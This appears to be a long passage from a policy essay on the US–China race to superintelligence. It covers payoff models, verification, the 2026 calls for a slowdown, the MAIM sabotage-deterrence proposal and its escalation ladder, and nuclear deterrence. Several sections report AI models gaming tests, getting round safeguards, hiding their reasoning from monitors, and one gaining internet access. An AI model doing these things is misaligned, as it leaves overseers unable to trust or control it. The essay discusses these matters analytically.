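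Now suppose a government that races alone gets 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* from holding back. Each government should race however much it trusts the other. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 4, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dispute is therefore about how much a state gains by racing alone, which depends partly on how hard AI is to control. Suppose that being the only country with superintelligence is worth 6 if people can control it and 0 if they can't. The expected value is 5 if the chance of losing control is one in six, 4 if it is one in three, and 3 if it is one in two. Mutual restraint is also worth 4, so two ministers with the same values could disagree about racing because one is more confident than the other that engineers can control AI. A risk of war, or of dictatorship at home, would also lower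 the expected value of racing alone.

Aschenbrenner thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma, since he expects each side to gain enormously by cheating on a treaty. President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins implies much the same. It is harder to tell which game House Speaker Mike Johnson has in mind when he says that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", because someone sure that China will race should want to race in either game, to avoid the payoff of 0.

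A state can cooperate with less confidence in its rival only if it finds racing alone less attractive compared with mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman aren't quite right to argue that states could cooperate without being very sure of each other because a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint. If we add 3 to the payoffs for mutual restraint and for racing alone, making them 7 and 6, the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing doubles, but each state still needs the same 50 per cent confidence in its rival. If the payoff for racing alone were only 2 in the original table, confidence above one third would be enough.

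Their example shows how confident a state might need to be that its rival will hold back. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it regards as equally bad. Because the second risk is larger, it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. If it put the chance of losing control at 40 per cent, it would need to be only a little more than 60 per cent sure. Governments that see a higher risk of losing control can therefore accept weaker guarantees from their rivals.

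A state might even think a race worse than submission. If mutual racing had a value of −1 in the original table, holding back would be best whatever the rival did. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned this way about the remote possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, saying it was better to accept Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials will reason the other way. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

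### Why verification matters

In a trust dilemma, verification helps by giving each side better reason to believe that the other is holding back. It can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if it works fast enough, because a state can race alone only until its rival finds out. If the rival would notice at once and start racing too, a state that cheated would go from a payoff of 4 for mutual restraint to 1 for a mutual race, without ever getting the 5 for racing alone. How quickly inspectors have to notice cheating depends on how fast AI improves, and in an intelligence explosion a few weeks might be too long.

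But inspections can give away secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes less secure. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They argue that arms control is easiest when outsiders can easily tell the two uses apart and the technology has not spread far through the economy and armed forces, because inspectors then don't have to look closely and won't see much else.

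AI in general does badly on both counts. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also plan them for an army. But Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. Satellites could detect the construction, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks. A government could also protect its secrets by keeping its training chips separate from those that run its military AI.

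This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. AI companies use their models to develop the next ones, so the same data centre could serve customers or do AI research, and satellite images wouldn't show which. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing, which is the kind of information states least want to reveal.

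Vaynman and Volpe have also proposed an "AI cartel". Members of an oil cartel all earn more when they limit production, but each can profit by secretly pumping extra, so the cartel lasts only if members can catch cheats. A group of leading AI powers would have the same problem. It would have fewer members to watch than a worldwide treaty, but countries outside it could catch up while its members held back.

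Some cooperation doesn't need inspectors. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share its safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an early step. But sharing may be harder for AI than it was for those devices, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

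### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Amodei asked for much less in his September essay, where he also explained why he had changed his mind about a pause. He thought one made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Studying them to learn how to control advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet.

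His proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company follows a practice in banking, where regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. This form of verification could let companies check one another's promises, which they now mostly have to take on trust.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. In effect, he hopes to slow down without letting China overtake, and the plan depends on China accepting that bargain. He also sees a tension in Anthropic's position, because a company in the lead has more influence over how others treat safety but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. The legislation he outlined in November would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

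The other company heads supported him in general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to let in outside evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slowdown (Népszava, *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*). But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would do much less to prevent an accident that starts inside a laboratory, as the Hugging Face incident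 did.

Officials treated the proposal mostly as a threat to the American lead. The president wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, called AI a race the United States cannot lose. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

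Stanley's phrase does not describe the proposal very well. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators unilaterally, but the limits on progress were to apply to all the leading companies in democracies. Stanley's main example of the Pentagon's use of AI was GenAI.mil, a platform with up to two million weekly users. They use models that companies have already built, and would keep them if the next generation took longer. Slower progress would hurt the Pentagon only if later models offered a large military advantage, or if China didn't slow down too. Népszava reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal raised a different objection, that an AI which breaks into websites and damages systems would be as dangerous to the Pentagon as to anyone else.

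David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He said they didn't need anyone's permission, and suspected that they were partly trying to avoid lawsuits over damage their products might cause. But if Brundage is right about competition, a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, even if it needs no one's permission. Antitrust law may also keep competitors from agreeing on limits, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

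Washington is still open to some cooperation. During the Chinese president's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline would help the two governments tell an accident from an attack, and neither would have to slow its AI development to use it.

### Whether competition has made companies careless

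OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company gave these dates in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that fell short of its safety standards, and built Control Room, a system to watch its models' computing jobs and stop dangerous ones, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports. Altman said he would put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

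Each of these decisions put the developer at a disadvantage in a market where rivals release new models every few months. They are good evidence that competition does not make companies ignore every danger. But the September pause lasted only eleven days, and it followed a failure that OpenAI could hardly ignore. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Short delays are weak evidence of what it would do if safety required a six-month delay and its competitors carried on.

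*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's summary of their worries, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to game the tests and get round safeguards. The most advanced models also hide their reasoning more often, and sometimes give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

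Much of this is evidence that AI is hard to control, which would be true even without competition. Some employees' fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety bears more directly on Brundage's argument. Two researchers who left Anthropic in the weeks around Amodei's September essay publicly made similar complaints. Jacob Coxon said companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Joe Benton said they were "underinvesting in safety", according to Singh. Insiders know things outsiders don't, but those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. The companies keep the details of their unreleased models secret, so nobody outside can check.

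Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that the largest companies agree in advance on a level of capability they would not exceed without extra safety guarantees. Inc. Russia notes that no agreement binds the whole industry. His proposal suggests that even senior people at a company that has paused on its own don't want to rely on voluntary pauses. Investors still expect better models. xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round to speed up its development of AI and infrastructure, and Anthropic has taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public.

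All of this evidence comes from companies, and a race between governments might be worse. A company whose AI causes serious damage can face lawsuits and lose customers, which gives it a commercial reason to be careful. A secret state project would have no customers to lose, and its managers might believe that coming second meant submitting to an enemy. But a government, unlike a company, can order every laboratory in the country to stop at the same time.

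## Deterring a rival's AGI project by threatening sabotage

A government can order its own laboratories to stop, but not a rival's. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time that countries should agree to halt frontier AI development and be willing to bomb any data centre that broke the agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) brought a related idea into the mainstream of American security debate, where they had connections that Yudkowsky lacked. Schmidt was already well known in Washington for his work on AI policy, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies and works for the Pentagon. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.

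"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate other countries or escape human control. If every government knew this, none would have much reason to try building one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

### Turning the danger of attack into a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues start their proposal by objecting to a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that pursuing one means assuming China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of dying in an American accident, without trying to prevent either. Even a project that kept control of its AI and never reached superintelligence could do damage, because Beijing would still treat the attempt as a severe escalation.

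Katzke and Futerman had made a similar case a few months earlier, and took the risk of attack as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues want to put that risk to use. They describe a ladder of measures that a worried state could climb:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs badly.
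3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power stations that supply it.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or drones destroy the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

An escalation ladder gives the rival several chances to back down. To keep small attacks from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain the steps to one another in advance and build large data centres far from cities. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was following the rules, so the inspecting country would learn few secrets.

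MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, aims to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help them make a virus or attack a power grid. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, laboratories would protect their models from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The third, competitiveness, is largely about deployment. It includes bringing AI and drones into the armed forces, making advanced chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan, writing laws for AI agents and managing disruption from automation. Superpowers would therefore keep competing over AI, but none would race to build superintelligence.

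Critics have had trouble telling whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats it as a forecast that great powers will use force to stop rivals from racing. Hendrycks has defended it as both. He thinks states will be tempted to sabotage one another whatever anyone advises, and that rules and warnings would make this less dangerous.

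### What the threat needs in order to work

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tested the proposal against seven conditions from the study of deterrence. Most of them come down to three requirements: the state making the threat must be able to see when its rival crosses the line, it must have an attack that works, and the rival must believe it would use that attack. The rival must also believe that it will be left alone if it complies.

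#### A visible trigger

Hendrycks and colleagues draw their main line at an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define this as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research that people do with AI's help. They say that if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation by themselves, a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting the work.

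A laboratory could approach that point a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a "salami slicing" problem, because no single step would seem worth a war. The growing role of AI in AI research, which alarmed Amodei in September 2026, looks a lot like this gradual approach.

Abecassis thinks a recursion is also much too late a trigger, since an attacker might have very little time to notice it and respond. But choosing an earlier trigger is hard. A model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and they can add to a model's abilities after training by giving it new tools. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge all this with less information than the developers have.

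Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, and that a deterrent doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They haven't specified how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold. The comparison is limited, however, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but outsiders might not notice when a laboratory's last human researchers stopped making the decisions.

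Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state would need inspectors to know whether its rival had crossed the line, but could get them only by making a threat that depended on already knowing. It could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary data centres or property unrelated to AI, but governments tend to resist that kind of blackmail.

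He would rather draw the line at something visible, such as making the most advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. This would be much easier to monitor, but it would delay some of AI's benefits and be much harder to get governments to agree to. In 2026 a limit low enough to matter would probably cover data centres that already serve ordinary customers.

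#### An attack that works

Frontier AI projects are currently vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in 2026 and knocked out some American military systems, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

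Damaging a project is easier than ending it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might well notice interference, and they can restart from a saved copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to spread across different kinds of hardware with different owners, any of whom could stop it by switching off the power. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both sides without stopping either. He admits that these games are a limited sample.

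The number of targets an attacker must hit depends on its goal. Wrecking one training run might take a single well-placed attack. Preventing the rival from starting again elsewhere would take many more. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

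How well a threat of sabotage deters a rival depends heavily on whether sabotage would stop the project or only delay it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If the threat is only to destroy the project, the state has little reason to give it up.

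Sabotage would have to be very reliable to deter a government that values getting superintelligence first far more than the project costs. Let *V* be the value the government puts on getting it first, *C* the cost of the project and *s* the chance that sabotage stops it. If giving up is worth nothing, racing is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *C* on average. Suppose *V* is 100 and *C* is 2. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, racing is still worth 8, and sabotage would have to work more than 98 per cent of the time to make racing worth less than giving up. Alternatively, an attacker whose sabotage works 90 per cent of the time could make up the difference by inflicting further damage worth about 9 whenever the sabotage succeeds.

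These numbers are only illustrative, and a cautious leader might refuse a gamble that usually fails, even if its expected gain is positive. A high risk of losing control would also make winning less attractive. But the calculation supports Abecassis's conclusion that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, and therefore on its most dangerous steps.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might switch to safer methods if its rivals threatened only the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". These are real benefits, but they would slow the race and inform rivals about it without deterring the state from racing.

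#### A threat the rival believes

China might not dare to attack American data centres even if it could. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile attack on American soil would be riskier still. Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risk of American superintelligence, especially if they weren't sure it was coming or what it could do.

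The threat also conflicts with current norms, under which training large models is routine and bombing another country's data centres in peacetime would be an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once security officials understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think trying to achieve total dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war.

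According to Mazarr, most reports so far suggest that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching and consider the use of AI as important as its raw capability. A government with that outlook has little reason to risk a war to stop a rival's training run.

#### A promise to hold back

Deterrence also requires restraint. If China expects the United States to sabotage its laboratories whatever it does, it gains nothing by avoiding a recursion.

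This requirement gets less attention than the others, and MAIM has trouble meeting it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber forces will need little encouragement to prepare attacks on AI data centres, since spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt them is their job "even in low-stakes situations". That makes the threat more credible but the promise of restraint less so. A state that finds foreign malware in its data centre can't tell whether the intruder will attack only if a recursion begins or wants to hold back a competitor.

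Covert sabotage makes matters worse because the developers of a failed training run may not know whether to blame a hacker or their own mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence doesn't depend on knowing who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage is enough to discourage a project. But a victim that doesn't know why its project failed can't learn which activity to stop. Open warnings would be clearer, though they would give the rival time to move its work or strengthen its defences.

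The United States and China would also have to show that they were keeping to the limits themselves. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would help with this more than any threat could. They think states won't accept such inspections without strong pressure, which the fear of sabotage would supply. This is plausible, though a government that fears sabotage might equally hide its data centres and refuse to admit inspectors.

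### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, or MAD, under which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under MAD, only an attack provokes retaliation, so a country can own thousands of warheads, improve them and test its missiles. Under MAIM, a research programme would be enough to provoke an attack.

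Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and judge that MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious line, a visible violation, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means of retaliation would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether people could keep control of the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these features matter only for retaliation, and that a state that sabotages a project before it is finished doesn't need to survive a first strike. They are right, but the state still needs to be able to see the project and stop it.

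Mazarr thinks the comparison gets MAD backwards. Deterrence held during the Cold War because each side's weapons could survive an attack, which made striking first pointless. MAIM would depend on striking first. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, knowing that it might lose the ability to act if it waited too long.

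Hendrycks and Khoja say many of these dangers would come with any race to superintelligence, and that their proposals would reduce them. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That is a better parallel than MAD, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A case from the 1960s is also discouraging. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, yet President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

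They also describe MAIM as preemption. Strategists usually reserve that word for striking an enemy who is about to attack. Sabotaging a laboratory because of what its work might lead to is closer to a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Governments find preventive attacks harder to justify to other countries and to their own people.

### When states attack to stop a rival

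In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and ask how each would apply to AGI. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they apply this framework to three scenarios. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

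This is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on the trailing state being ready to attack. One likely reason for the difference is that a state without AGI has to act on a forecast, while a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and might use it to make an attack more effective. So the United States might be more tempted to strike China just after reaching AGI than China would have been to strike the United States just before.

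Leaders' beliefs about AGI affect the risk of an attack as much as the technology does. In a passage quoted by Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, Burdette and Demelash say an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders would need to hold much the same beliefs for MAIM to deter them. Teaching governments to take superintelligence seriously might therefore make the threat of sabotage more credible but also make war more likely.

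Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies at war adapt quickly to what their enemies do, so even a perfect intelligence would have few chances of an easy victory. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to attack a rival's project. But Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a government may attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

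Mueller describes three ways to avert such attacks:

- **Denial.** A state protects or hides its AI facilities and makes them easier to repair, so that an attack seems likely to fail.
- **Punishment.** It threatens to retaliate so severely that an attack would not be worthwhile. This is difficult when the attack is small, or when the attacker can deny responsibility for a hack, a sabotaged machine or an assassination.
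- **Inducements.** It offers openness about its work or a share of the technology, so that its rival prefers peace to attacking.

Protecting AI projects from attack conflicts directly with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, want AI projects to remain vulnerable and think heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue instead for making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. They draw on the Cold War, when each superpower made sure that enough of its nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

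Mazarr would add a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Under his plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare all of society for cyberattacks and other harm from AI. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no sudden moment when one country could dominate the rest.

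If he is right about that, resilience is the safer policy. But if an intelligence explosion happens, a hidden and well-protected laboratory is what a rival would fear most. Even if progress is gradual, his plan has a problem. He wants the United States to conceal and disperse parts of its own AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, both governments would find it harder to get the information meant to reassure them.

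### Planning for strikes on Chinese data centres

American discussion of sabotage has moved towards planning for it. On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama White House. Stokes does not assume that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate the others, but he wants American officials to rehearse when and how they would act against a Chinese AGI project. He also wants them to be ready to copy or steal the technology if China gets there first.

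He suggests starting with physical infiltration or cyberattacks, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". In the passages TechRadar quotes, he treats missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. At an online event the following week, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He also acknowledged that for decades American intelligence agencies had not been organised to steal technological secrets.

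Preparing an option is different from recommending it, and a government that had never considered it might make a worse decision in a crisis. But Chinese readers did not take the report as a neutral exercise. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that ideas from a think tank so close to official Washington could become policy. This was a small example of a security dilemma, since American planning for a remote possibility gave China another reason to protect its data centres.

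The plan is also less mutual than MAIM. Stokes wants to stop China from getting AGI first but does not propose that the United States leave its own projects open to Chinese sabotage, so China would have no assurance that holding back would make it safer. He still favours talks with China and notes that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI.

### What this means for the choice

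If MAIM works, neither the United States nor China would gain much from a crash programme to build superintelligence, because the other would disrupt it before it finished. Both would do better to spend the money on using AI in their economies and armed forces, and on the intelligence gathering, cyber units and inspections that would keep the deterrent working. Frontier development would still be worthwhile, since companies could build better models as long as they stopped short of having AI improve itself autonomously, but governments would have much less reason to put it ahead of everything else.

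Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM would preserve the present balance of power and make the United States give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fear of an authoritarian China might accept this loss if the alternative were war, but not if the threat of war were a bluff.

If nobody believes the threat of sabotage, the race goes on, and the value of winning it depends on how long a lead would last. Wildeford and Delaney describe how an American government might then protect its laboratories, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear lines and agreed steps. This strategy would make the careful pace and openness that Amodei wants much harder to achieve.

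MAIM could also fail if a state carried out its threat and the victim retaliated. The attacks would disrupt deployment as well as the race to AGI, since the same data centres can train new models and run existing ones for hospitals, banks and armies. A country that relied heavily on AI could then lose more than one that had barely begun to use it. Governments that put deployment first therefore need backup sites and ways to keep essential services running when their usual models are unavailable.

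## Whether being first would give a lasting advantage

If neither treaties nor threats of sabotage stop a race to AGI, the value of winning depends on what the winner could do before the others caught up. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that even a very long lead would be enough.

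### Why nuclear weapons limit what a leader could do

Fearon makes his case in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, an army had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the cities behind it. A state's safety therefore depended on the size of its forces, its economy and its alliances. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by anyone. By the same logic, a country that AGI had made enormously rich still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

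Fearon compares a great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. AGI would change this only if it let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, or block almost every weapon the rival launched.

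An attacker trying to disarm a rival would have to find and destroy all its missile submarines at about the same time. It would also have to hit road-mobile launchers, bombers that might be hidden or already in the air, and weapons in buried stores. AGI could interpret sensor data better, but thousands of machines and people would still have to perform as planned. If the attack depended on 1,000 separate steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, all of them would work only about 37 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent chance of complete success, each step could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. Planners can add spares, so a real attack would not depend on every step, but one missed submarine could still destroy several cities.

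No one could test the plan realistically either. A navy can practise tracking its own submarines, but it can't rehearse destroying another country's entire arsenal. AGI might build a better simulation, but its users would be risking their own cities by relying on it, and Fearon points out that they would have trouble telling whether it was better or just misleading.

The defender could meanwhile make the attacker's task harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and letting commanders choose routes by tossing a coin, so that no intelligence could predict them from the information it has. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could patrol large inland lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Hackers might disable a rival's command system, but only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the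 government. Edward Geist of RAND, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from so many sensors well enough.

Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder. The defender would have to distinguish missiles from decoys, intercept them as they change course unpredictably, and succeed the first time. A perfect shield against missiles would also encourage rivals to deliver their weapons in other ways. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently partly because of American missile defences.

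Fearon expects AGI to matter in war. It could help a country seize or defend territory that its rival doesn't consider worth a nuclear war, and he thinks China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and help many kinds of actors spread propaganda that destroys public trust.

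Fearon's argument also applies only to states whose nuclear forces are well prepared. A country with a few submarines, mostly kept in port, would need years to build more or hide them better. If a rival could attack within months, these countermeasures might come too late. The length of a lead therefore matters even if Fearon is right about the technology. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have both worked with the Carnegie Endowment, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the most important question about AI's effect on global security was whether it would undermine secure nuclear retaliation. If it didn't, they thought, even a state with a massive lead in AGI couldn't fully impose its will.

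### What an unforeseen invention could justify

Advocates of racing can reply that a superintelligence might find a way to disarm a rival that no human has thought of. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could end the mutual vulnerability that has held since the late 1950s. History offers some support for this view, because it shows that experts' inability to imagine a weapon is poor evidence that nobody could build one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

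But the same reasoning can support almost any conclusion. A superintelligence might discover an unforeseen weapon, but a slightly weaker one might discover a cheap defence against it, or the leader's AI might escape control. Fearon calls this kind of argument "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He adds that if AGI could have godlike powers, racing for it would make little sense, because no institution, including one's own government, could be trusted to control them.

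A country would also have to build the unforeseen weapon, and its leaders would have to trust it. The atomic bomb surprised most of the world, but its makers could test one in the desert first, and Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A new method of disarming China could not be fully tested before it was used in war, and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons if it failed.

The possibility of an unforeseen weapon is therefore a good reason to take precautions. A government could search for weaknesses in its own submarines and command systems, watch for signs of a breakthrough elsewhere, and avoid falling far behind in AI. But if nobody can assign even a rough probability to the danger, a government can't conclude from it that racing is safer than holding back, or work out how much to spend. Anyone who wants to justify a dangerous race needs to describe at least one plausible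 way the leader could defeat a nuclear deterrent and know in advance that the attack would work.

### Turning AGI into power

Jacob Stokes reaches a similar conclusion in "Superpowers and AGI", which he published with CNAS in August 2026. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and describes five ways in which it could change the balance between the United States and China:

1. It could boost economic growth and the capacity to produce things.
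2. It could give one country more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
3. It could provide new military capabilities.
4. It could act against its makers' wishes on a large scale, or escape their control.
5. It could have political consequences further down the line.

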